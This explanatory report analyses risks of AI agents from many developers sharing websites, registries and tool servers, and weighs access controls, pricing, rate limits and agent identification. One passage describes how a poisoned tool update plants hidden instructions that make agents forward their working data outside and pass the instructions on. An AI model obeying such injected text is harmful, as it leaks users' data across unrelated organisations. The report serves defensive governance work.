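# Governing AI agents from many developers on shared infrastructure

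## Why one developer's safety does not protect shared infrastructure

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, running code or buying, with little step-by-step human direction. While a chatbot can suggest a flight, an agent can also book it by opening the airline's website, filling in the form and paying. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. The software also determines which websites, files and tools the agent can reach, and whether a person has to approve an action first.

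A single agent can involve up to four parties: a model developer that trains the underlying model, an agent developer that adds the software to make it a product, a deployer that puts the product to work, and a user who gives it tasks. Here, "developer" means anyone who builds either the model or the agent. Sometimes one company does nearly all of this work. OpenAI, for instance, makes both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to the businesses that deploy them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They point out that a company in HubSpot's position cannot foresee every way its customers will use its agents, while the customers cannot inspect the model.

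Agents from all these sources use the same websites, networks, code hosts such as GitHub, and package registries, which are public stores of ready-made code that other programs download and build on. These services are shared infrastructure, meaning that agents from many developers use them and none of those developers controls them. An infrastructure operator runs one of these services and can admit, slow or refuse agents there. Agents also add to the infrastructure they share. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on public servers that offer tools to agents, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

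A developer can test its own agent, narrow its permissions and switch it off, but it can't do this to other developers' agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) list the main methods for making AI safe, from training on human feedback to monitoring a model's written reasoning, and note that researchers mostly developed them with a single powerful system in mind. Testing one agent may not reveal harm that arises only when many agents use the same service.

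### Overload, contamination and common failure

Agents can overload shared infrastructure even when none of them is bad. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that shares a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever this helps its own task, so the credits run out well before the reset and every task stalls, even those of agents that used little.

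The incentive to hold back is even weaker between organisations. Suppose an extra batch of requests is worth $1 to the deployer who sends it, but slows a package registry enough to cost each of 100 deployers, including the sender, 5 cents. The sender gains $1 and loses 5 cents, so it sends the batch. If all 100 do the same, each gains $1 and loses $5. The $4.95 that each batch costs the other deployers is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it.

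The registry's capacity is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep users out and each user's share leaves less for the others. A website fits that description less well the better its operator can recognise agents and turn them away. The loss in the example comes from open access, where anyone may use a resource without limit. A deployer who holds back gives up a dollar and gets 5 cents of the saving. The others collect the rest and may go on sending, which is free riding: enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint fails here because organisations whose agents take more soon crowd out the one whose agents take less.

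Agents can also attack a shared service or leave something harmful in it for others to pick up. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses, agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a package-registry cache. Reid and colleagues trace how contamination would spread from a popular, community-run server of tools. An attacker slips an update into one tool, which still returns the data that agents expect but now adds hidden instructions, such as to forward the agent's working data to an outside address. Some agents follow the instructions. Others summarise the answer for another agent and pass the instructions on in the summary. Within hours, the instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. A careful developer can reduce its own exposure by having its agent treat everything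 from such a server as untrusted, but it cannot remove the contamination from the server.

Another risk is common failure, in which many agents go wrong together because they run on the same model. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts the market share of the three companies behind those families at 80% and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application that depends on it. It also notes that each company maintains several model families that fail in different ways, which reduces the risk.

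Variety among models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Errors were somewhat more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports the same pattern in code. In an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, a majority vote among five models' programs delivered less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026)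 warns that agents from different firms may also settle on similar strategies without collaborating.

How much of this agreement reflects a common flaw is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave. Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more tempting, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. The 60% figure is therefore better evidence that models make the same mistakes than of how much a shared origin contributes to them.

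For whoever runs the shared service, the cause matters less than the effect, and Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, work that out for a crowd of agents. They split each agent's action into a part that moves the system towards the truth and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between any two agents, the average remainder of N agents has the variance

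(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The left-hand term shrinks as agents join, but the right-hand term, ρσ², stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. Ten agents would reduce the variance to 0.0111, and ten thousand would reduce it only to about 0.010. If their errors were independent, ten agents would reduce it to 0.0021.

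The correlation rose with the models' general capability. Sharing a provider did not predict it, but with only 21 pairs of models, this is weak evidence against the company effect that Kim and colleagues found in a far larger sample. Similarity between models is not always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices stayed closer to true value as language models made up more of the traders. When every model read the same false commentary, adding more of them made prices less accurate, and pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were language models. Ross and colleagues leave open whether other shared systems behave like this market.

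### Harms that add up and weakest links

How much one developer's care protects everyone else depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the main cases in 1983, and Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the example of a wall that defends a city. If the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work, all effort counts. If attackers come over at the lowest point, the builders face a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful builder determines everyone's safety. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough, which economists call the best-shot case.

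Overload depends roughly on the total traffic from all developers. If a developer whose agents cause 10% of the harmful traffic on a service eliminates that traffic, the total harmful traffic falls by 10%, provided that no other developer adds more in its place. That reduction is useful, and it may be enough to prevent overload on a server near its limit.

One poisoned package can be enough to contaminate shared infrastructure. If 100 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a serious breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. If one of those developers instead has no chance of causing a breach, the figure falls only to 1 − 0.99^99, or 63.0%.

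| Who improves | Fall in harmful traffic | Yearly chance of at least one serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 63.4% |
| One developer, with 10% of the traffic, becomes perfect | 10% | 63.0% |
| Ten developers, with 80% of the traffic, become perfect | 80% | 59.5% |
| All 100 halve their traffic and their risk | 50% | 39.4% |

In this example, ten large developers could solve most of the traffic problem but would barely reduce the risk of a breach. The figures assume that every developer starts with the same 1% risk. If the large developers account for more of the risk, their precautions would reduce it more.

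The breach example is close to a weakest-link case but does not strictly fit Varian's definition. Under that definition, only the lowest level of care counts, so one developer's move from good to perfect would change nothing, whereas here it lowers the risk of a breach by 0.4 percentage points. Cornes (2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker link". In these cases, one party's care is worth more when the others are careful too. Here, the last developer could remove a full percentage point of risk if the other 99 were already perfect, but none if one of them were certain to cause a breach.

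Varian also works out how much effort each participant would choose when acting independently, weighing the value v of a working system to itself against the cost c of its own effort. Where efforts add up, the participant with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work, the rest free ride, and the total falls short of what would be best for the group. In the weakest-link case, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level, because effort above the minimum adds nothing. If participants value the system equally but differ in their costs, the outcome therefore depends on the lowest-cost participant in the additive case and the highest-cost participant in the weakest-link case. A larger group is likely to include both lower-cost and higher-cost members, so additive systems become more reliable as participants join and weakest-link systems become less reliable. The weakest-link result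 is a concern for a package registry open to anyone's agent.

Varian finds that when all participants are identical, a weakest-link system can reach the level that is best for the group without outside intervention. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, and their experiments supported this. Presumably people do their part when they can see that one shirker spoils the result for everyone, including the shirker. Agent developers are less likely to cooperate in this way because they differ widely in resources and in what they stand to lose if a registry fails, and someone who builds an agent to attack the registry loses nothing by its failure.

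The 63.4% figure assumes that developers' failures are independent. Suppose instead that all 100 developers build on one model, and that a single flaw in it, with a 1% chance of surfacing in a given year, would make every one of their agents cause a breach. The chance of any breach in a year falls from 63.4% to 1%, but 100 breaches would then happen together, so the expected number per year is still one. Agent developers can do little about such a flaw, whereas the model developer can protect all 100 of them with one repair.

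There are four main proposals for protecting the infrastructure that a developer's agents share with others, which the developer cannot secure alone. Infrastructure operators could set access conditions, such as a limit on how many requests an agent may make in a given time. Agent identification would let others learn which agent is acting and who answers for it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for this as increasingly important to security. Liability would make developers and deployers pay for the harm their agents cause, though AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) leaves open how courts should divide it among users, developers and intermediaries. Common limits would bind everyone at once, for example through quotas that give each user a share of a fixed total. The rival view is that safety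 work by the leading model developers is mostly enough, because nearly all prominent agents run on a handful of models and, as Staufer and colleagues note, evaluators can concentrate on those few.

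## The case for letting infrastructure operators set the terms of access

An infrastructure operator pays for the servers that agents use, sees their requests and can refuse them. Some people would therefore let operators set the terms of access. They argue that a service can then protect itself whatever developers do, without having to know whether a developer tested its agent well or persuade a hundred deployers to hold back. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, treats the problem as one of capacity in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200 has to drop some of them, and its owner has no reason to buy more capacity for visitors who bring it nothing.

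In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly expects private actors to build most of the systems and protocols that agents need, because doing so is profitable. He expects people to prefer agents they can control, which will lead developers to add spending limits and undo functions. Website operators want to block spam without losing customers who shop through an agent, so they will want ways to tell the two apart. Private companies also championed the encryption of web connections, which Chan takes as a sign that they will invest in security.

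Chan makes an exception for systemic risks, such as an attack that hijacks several businesses' agents at once because they all come from one AI company. Few customers choose an agent by how much it adds to these risks, so a company earns little by reducing them. Chan describes two remedies that need many companies to act together. They could pool anonymised records of agent behaviour to spot large failures early, and they could agree on "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. Competitors may share too little for this to work. In finance, the United States created a council to watch for system-wide risks only after the crisis of 2008, and its securities regulator standardised trading halts after the crash of 1987.

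Even here, Chan would have governments monitor the situation and intervene significantly only if there is evidence that private systems are failing. The only task that clearly needs a government is giving access to its systems for checking official IDs. Chan acknowledges that companies may not follow their incentives as rationally as the argument assumes. The tools operators already use offer one way to test that assumption.

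### Asking agents to stay out

The simplest tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a site automated visitors may read. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of leading sites ban AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% ban all bots. The file doesn't block access itself, so a program that ignores it can still read the site.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested which AI services request robots.txt, the file that lists a site's rules for bots. They ran two web servers, put a tag in every page address, and asked the services questions that only those pages could answer. They then used the server logs to see how each service had fetched the page. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested it. The evidence on xAI, which makes Grok, is weaker. Its fetcher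 presents itself as an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser, so Chen and colleagues could not have recognised a request for the file as coming from xAI. Their servers also allowed all bots to access every page, so the test shows which services check the rules but not how each would treat a ban.

OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply when a person's question triggers the visit. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google and Perplexity take much the same view, while Anthropic says that all of its bots obey the file. The standard covers crawlers and does not address visits triggered by a user.

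Estimates of how often bots break the rules vary widely. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), from a company that sells publishers a paywall for bots, reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%, according to Digiday. In the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land, TollBit found that about 15% of identified page fetchers in Europe reached pages that sites had closed to them. That figure covers one region and one type of bot, so it does not show that compliance improved.

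Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, by contrast, reports that bots follow the rules 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 sites. That figure is an average over every kind of bot, and AI assistants make up under 4% of bot traffic, so they could break the rules on a third of their visits and the average could still be about 98.5%. Known Agents also sells software that manages robots.txt files, so it has an interest in the file appearing to work, while TollBit has the opposite interest.

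A ban can also hurt the site that issues it. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reviews research finding that bots obey stricter robots.txt rules less often, which makes the file least useful to the sites that want to exclude the most.

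### Rate limits and duplicate accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests one user or agent may make in a given time. It does not depend on goodwill because the operator's server enforces it. A common method is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that gains tokens at a steady refill rate until it reaches a maximum, the burst size. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. With a refill rate of r tokens per second and a burst size of b, the server accepts at most b + rt requests from an account in any period of t seconds.

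The burst size matters because agents' traffic is uneven. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which one question to an assistant could set off 10 to 40 page fetches. With a burst size of 40 and a refill rate of one token per second, the assistant could fetch 40 pages at once and then one more each second. Over a long period, it would average no more than 60 requests a minute.

Suppose a service with this limit can handle 10,000 requests a minute. A deployer with one account can use 0.6% of that capacity. A deployer with 1,000 accounts can send 60,000 requests a minute, six times what the service can handle, without any account exceeding its limit. Even 167 accounts would overload it. If all 1,000 buckets are full, the deployer can also send 40,000 requests at once, which would take the service four minutes to process.

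The operator could keep the server running by dropping everything above 10,000 requests a minute, but this would hurt its other users. Suppose they send 5,000 requests a minute alongside the deployer's 60,000. If the server drops requests at random, about 15% of requests get through, including only 769 from the other users. If the operator knew that one deployer held all 1,000 accounts, it could limit those accounts to a combined 60 requests a minute, and everyone else's requests would all get through.

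Per-account limits work only if it is hard for one deployer to open many accounts. A $5 charge to open an account would cost an ordinary user $5, but a deployer who wanted 1,000 accounts would pay $5,000. A verified ID or a long record of good use would also be hard to duplicate. Internet addresses are a poor substitute for accounts. The requests from xAI's fetcher came from more than a thousand networks, and when Chen and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. Blocking the other addresses might shut out ordinary users.

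Making accounts harder to get usually means giving up some privacy or openness. According to Cloudflare, access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. Cloudflare already accepts anonymous tokens that show a visitor has passed an earlier check, but nobody can cancel the visitor's remaining tokens if they then start to overload a site. Signed requests prove who sent them, so senders lose their anonymity.

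Public services face this problem too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to AI. In 14 of them, governments made access harder. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work quickly, but warn that obstacles like fees deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. With a digital identity system, an agency could instead limit the number of requests each person makes. That would not limit the length of requests, however, and 90% of the cases involved longer or more complex submissions. German social courts received some letters of over 4,000 pages.

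### Queues and back-off

When demand exceeds capacity only briefly, an operator can hold requests in a queue instead of refusing them. If a service that handles 10,000 requests a minute receives 12,000 a minute, it has a backlog of 20,000 after ten minutes, and a new request waits two minutes. The backlog shrinks only once fewer than 10,000 requests arrive per minute, so a queue helps little in a long surge unless senders slow down.

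Engineers call this kind of slowing down "back-off," and the internet has long relied on it. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes the usual rule, in which each computer raises its sending rate by a fixed amount while the network is clear and cuts it by a fixed proportion when it detects congestion. If all computers follow the rule, their rates converge to equal shares. Suppose two computers send 80 and 20 units over a congested link. Halving their rates to 40 and 10 cuts the gap from 60 to 30. The gap stays at 30 while both rates rise by equal amounts, then halves again at the next cut. But if one computer never cuts its rate, it gains whatever capacity the other gives up.

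A website's operator can ask clients to wait a set number of seconds before retrying by adding a Retry-After instruction to an error message. When Chen and colleagues sent a ten-second Retry-After with two kinds of error, no service waited ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one error and gave up after the other. Anthropic's gave up after both, which spares the server at least as much work as waiting would. The clearest problem was xAI's fetcher, which sent a median of six requests per question, many at the same time, whether or not the server was failing.

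### Charging for each request

A price gives deployers a reason to hold back even if they care nothing for the site. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, explain how Cloudflare plans to let sites collect one:

1. An agent requests a page.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and where to pay.
3. The agent pays in a digital currency pegged to the dollar and repeats the request with proof of payment.
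4. A third party verifies the payment, and the server returns the page.

Operators could, for example, charge one cent per request. This would remove the advantage of duplicate accounts, because 60,000 requests would cost $600 whether they came from one account or a thousand. Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service of this kind in July 2026, a month after Amazon Web Services took a similar step, according to The Defiant.

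The economics of setting the price is older than AI agents. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1995), in *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*, worked out the theory for services that slow down as use increases, including websites. Under congestion pricing, users pay for the delay that they cause others. If x requests arrive per minute and each waits for a time D(x), the total waiting time is x·D(x), and one more request increases it by

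D(x) + x·D′(x)

where D′(x) is the extra wait that one more request causes for each of the others. The sender already bears the first term, which is its own wait. The second term is the externality, and the congestion charge should equal its cost. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) applies the same principle to jobs that compete for AI models.

In the simplest textbook queue, D(x) is 1/(c − x) minutes, where c is the number of requests that the service can handle per minute. If c is 10,000, the effect of one more request is as follows:

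| Requests per minute | Wait for the new request | Extra wait for all others combined |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.012 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| 9,000 | 0.06 seconds | 0.54 seconds |
| 9,900 | 0.6 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 9,950 | 1.2 seconds | 239 seconds |

If a second of waiting costs a deployer a hundredth of a cent, the right charge per request is about 0.0001 cents at 5,000 requests a minute, 0.6 cents at 9,900 and 2.4 cents at 9,950. A flat price of one cent would deter harmless requests at quiet times and be too low at the busiest times. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) also criticizes flat prices for AI services, because two requests of equal size can cause very different delays depending on when they arrive.

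*Pricing the Internet* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1993) proposed a "smart market" to find the right congestion charge. Each packet of data would carry a bid, the network would admit the packets with the highest bids until it ran out of room, and the senders of all admitted packets would pay the same cut-off price. Congestion charges for drivers have proved hard to introduce. Only a handful of cities have them, and New York resisted the idea for almost 73 years, according to *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control*. Agents may be easier to charge than drivers, since software can compare prices and pay without bothering anyone.

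A charge that manages server load well may not pay publishers well. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all keep copies of the pages they fetch and use them to answer other customers' questions. Reusing a copy adds no load to the publisher's server, but a publisher that sells content by the crawl gets only one payment, however many readers the copy serves. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare is now moving from charging for each crawl to charging when an AI service uses the content in its results. This suits publishers better, but the charge no longer tracks the load on their servers.

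### Small services and harm elsewhere

All of these tools except robots.txt take staff time or money, and a code archive run by a few volunteers may have neither to spare. Large non-profits struggle too. Chen and colleagues cite a report from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that AI crawlers tend to request rarely read pages, so their requests miss its regional caches and reach its main data centres. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, suggest that a non-profit could block anyone who exceeds a rate limit until they pay. Ordinary use would remain free, and the payments would cover the extra load. But the free allowance brings back the duplicate-account problem, because a deployer with 1,000 accounts would get 1,000 allowances.

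The usual reply is that small services can get their defences from a large network company, sometimes for free. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) announces that even customers on its free plan can separately allow or block search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, add that a bot that loses Cloudflare's trust loses it across all the domains the company protects, which is a far stronger deterrent than a ban from one site.

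This protection has gaps. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default only on pages that carry ads, and only for new domains, so a volunteer project without ads has to turn on blocking manually. Agents that look like a person using a browser are also hard to block. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites evidence that challenges meant to separate people from bots do not reliably stop browsing agents.

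Companies that sell these defences also supply much of the evidence that sites need them. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare attributes 57.5% of webpage requests to bots, while Thales, another security company, attributes 53% of traffic to them. Known Agents puts their share at 35% of visits. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. Akamai, which sells bot management, relies on TollBit's figures when it warns publishers that AI bots threaten their finances. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to tests like that of Chen and colleagues, academics who published their code and data, though it does not make the companies' figures wrong.

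A service that blocks agents may push their traffic to other services. Suppose two sites host the same software documentation, each can handle 10,000 requests a minute, and agents send 8,000 to each. If one site blocks agents and they all turn to the other, it receives 16,000 and fails. Not all blocked traffic would move, however. Galilee and colleagues report that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since their last visit, and many of those requests might disappear if blocked. Researchers could measure how much traffic moves by comparing the logs of similar sites before and after one of them blocks agents.

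Operators also have little reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Agents can download a poisoned package without exceeding any rate limit, and most of the damage falls on the organisations that install it. Suppose a package registry could prevent such attacks with checks that cost $50,000 a year, and that the attacks would otherwise cost the registry $20,000 a year in lost trust and repairs, and its users $1 million. The checks are well worth having, but the registry would lose money by paying for them. Its users could share the cost, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. A network company with many customers has more reason to prevent the attacks, since it may serve both the registry and some of the victims, but it too bears only part of the loss.

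Chan's exception covers this kind of gap. He leaves for future work the question of how much evidence of failure would justify stronger government intervention.

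## The case for tying every agent to an accountable party

Many of an operator's tools work badly when it cannot tell whose agents are visiting. A deployer with 1,000 accounts can get around a per-account limit, and an agent that a site has banned can come back under another name. Victims also cannot sue someone they cannot find. Some people therefore argue that identification has to come before these other measures.

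*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to cars, which are connected to their drivers through number plates and registries. An agent is not a legal person, so courts need to find a person or company behind it. In what the paper calls "identity binding", someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep this link private and release the name only when a victim needs it for legal action, much as internet providers share customers' details with criminal investigators.

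Identity binding would make it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Identity binding could also make people more willing to deal with a stranger's agent, just as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when a ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity.

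Not everything depends on identification, however. A charge for each request, for example, works the same whoever pays it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) lists several reasons to identify agents, including liability, security and better service. She points out that each may call for different information, and that a service may not need to identify the agent.

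### Four questions an identifier may answer

An identifier may show which software is acting, who developed it, who deployed it, or which user it is acting for. Suppose a hotel's website receives 5,000 bookings in an hour that nobody intends to keep. If a bug in the agent caused them, the developer can fix it for every hotel. If a travel company set up the agent to hold a room at every hotel it considers, the hotel needs to reach that deployer. If one user is using a well-built agent to keep a competitor's rooms empty, the hotel wants to block that user without blocking the agent's other users.

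Identifying the software can mean identifying a program or one running copy of it. Flanagan describes a recent discussion of this difference at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Chan and colleagues call the running copy an "agent instance". Each instance has its own memory, tools and user, so two instances of the same agent may deserve different treatment.

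The main schemes answer different questions:

| Scheme | Which software? | Which developer? | Which deployer? | Which user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that the agent sends with its request | Claimed but not proved | Sometimes claimed | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth, a signature on each request | The service that signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | No |
| Registry of agents and their owners | Yes | If it is the registered owner | If it is the registered owner | No |
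| Agent ID, a record for each instance | Yes, down to the instance | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Hashed User ID, a code for each account | No | No | No | One account, without a name |

### How Web Bot Auth works

Most agents that identify themselves do so with a name in the "user-agent" line of their requests or with a published list of internet addresses. Anyone can copy the name. The addresses are unreliable because several companies may rent the same servers, and the lists change. Cloudflare therefore proposed in 2025 that agents sign their requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, which works as follows:

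1. The company that runs the agent, or the browser service that the agent uses, creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key, but nobody can make new ones with it.
2. The company publishes the public key in a directory at a web address that it controls.
3. Before each request, the agent signs the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the directory, the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. It sends the signature along with the request.
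4. The site fetches the directory, or uses a stored copy, and finds the key with that fingerprint. It then checks the signature and the expiry time. A network company such as Cloudflare can do this on the site's behalf.
5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rules for that directory address. It can admit the agent, limit its rate or block it.

A request from an agent that runs at agent.example to a shop at shop.example might carry the following information:

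| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | shop.example | Makes the signature useless at other sites |
| Signature-Agent | agent.example | Tells the shop where to find the public key |
| Created | 12:00 | Starts the period of validity |
| Expires | 12:05 | Ends it |
| Key ID | k7Qx... | Picks out one key in the directory |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Shows what the signature is for |
| Signature | 9fT2... | Lets the shop check everything above |

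The expiry time matters because someone who sees the request could copy its signature. In this example, the copied signature would work for any request to shop.example until 12:05, so a signature made for reading a price list could be used to place an order. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. An agent can reduce the risk by also signing the page address and the type of request, though they leave this optional. To protect the content of an order, the agent would also have to sign a digest of that content.

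A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from agent.example signed the request, not that the intent is good, the behaviour safe or the user honest. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page will still send requests with valid signatures, and so will an agent used by a fraudster who pays for an ordinary subscription. Meunier and Major leave each site to decide which signers to trust, and their protocol gives sites no way to share opinions about an agent.

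The protocol is still a draft. According to the IETF's record, the official working group's first version was approved on 1 September 2026, replacing a draft that individuals had submitted. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, intend the protocol to become a formal standard. That requires further review, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

Companies are already using Web Bot Auth, although its text is not final. OpenAI was signing all requests from Operator, its early browsing agent, when Cloudflare made its first proposal. In *The age of agents*, Lee announced Cloudflare's first group of "signed agents" in August 2025: ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Payment companies are also interested because merchants need to distinguish customers' shopping agents from fraudulent bots. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*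 that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare (2025) announced that American Express would use it too. These announcements do not show how much agent traffic is signed, and the scheme does not cover agents that never sign.

Some of these signatures can also identify the company running a browser without identifying the application using it. Browserbase, for example, runs browsers for other companies' AI applications. If it signs with one key for all of them, a site can't tell from the signature which application sent a request. Cloudflare has avoided this problem with its URL Scanner, which runs on Cloudflare's browser service but has a separate signature, so sites can treat it differently from the service's other customers.

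### Registries and agent IDs

A signature leads to a web address, but someone still has to connect that address to a responsible party. The least demanding method is disclosure. Cloudflare, in its principles for AI bots, asks companies to name the legal entity responsible for each bot and give a point of contact. A companion draft at the IETF (2026) describes a "Signature Agent Card", a file in which the signer states its identity, purpose and expected request rate, though a dishonest signer could lie in it.

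Esther Dyson, the founding chair of ICANN, which oversees the internet's domain names, wants a registry with stricter rules. She argues that people have to be accountable for AI, often through the organisations they control, because an AI does not fear prison and anyone can copy it. She supports the Agent Community Foundation, a group that hopes to run a new .agent domain. Owners would have to meet transparency and liability requirements to register agents there. Dyson would also make them buy liability insurance, because she trusts an insurer with its own money at risk more than a marketing firm.

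The foundation planned to apply through a route that ICANN reserves for community groups, since it could not afford to win an auction. Dyson hoped for a decision in 2027. She discloses that she advises the foundation. She says Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud support it, but OpenAI and the other biggest AI companies had not signed on. The registry would be voluntary, and she expects it to serve mainly agents for consumers and small businesses. A dishonest owner could use another domain, so .agent would help most if sites gave registered agents better access.

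Chan and colleagues' agent IDs would be more specific, identifying each instance of an agent. An ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to the user's verified identity, or to certificates covering, for example, which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it. If an instance caused harm, a site could act against that instance alone, as an operating system can stop one program while the others keep running. An ID might also help investigators spot when the same agent was harming several services.

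Such records are only as useful as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe (now TrustArc), which sold websites certificates for their privacy policies but often did not check the policies. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Presumably the certificate was most valuable to sites that visitors had reason to distrust. This is a serious problem for any agent registry funded by registration fees, and the best argument for Dyson's insurance requirement. An insurer that approves bad agents has to pay for the damage, at least if victims can bring successful claims.

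The rules for joining a directory of agents could also exclude small developers whose agents do no harm. Cloudflare keeps a list of bots and agents it has verified, which its customers can use to decide whom to admit. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* announces BotBase, a newer Cloudflare directory that also covers bots that behave badly. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that applicants must meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive entries. Agent Community backs the rival .agent registry, which would need its own admission rules.

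### Acting against one user

None of these methods helps much when a popular agent is well built but one of its users is dishonest. Suppose 100,000 people use the same agent and one of them has it try stolen passwords at a shop. If the shop can identify only the agent, it has to block all 100,000 or put up with the attack. Cloudflare acknowledges that blocking the source of an attack, its usual response, could shut out people who only want their agent to order a pizza.

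Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes a solution to this for agents that run on a company's servers instead of the user's device, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Such an agent stands between the user and the site, so the site no longer sees who is visiting. Sites used to be able to block such services and ask people to switch them off, but Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Its "Intermediation Principle" holds that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent stands between them. A site should therefore be able to recognise the user and hold that person accountable. It should also be able to recognise the agent and the company that runs it and hold them accountable, since an agent can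 do things that no person could.

The proposal sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale makes sense because a site needs little information about someone reading a public page and much more about someone buying on credit. People could also volunteer an identity. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare offers users a permanent web address they can assign to their agents so that merchants know who is buying, and that users can choose to remain pseudonymous.

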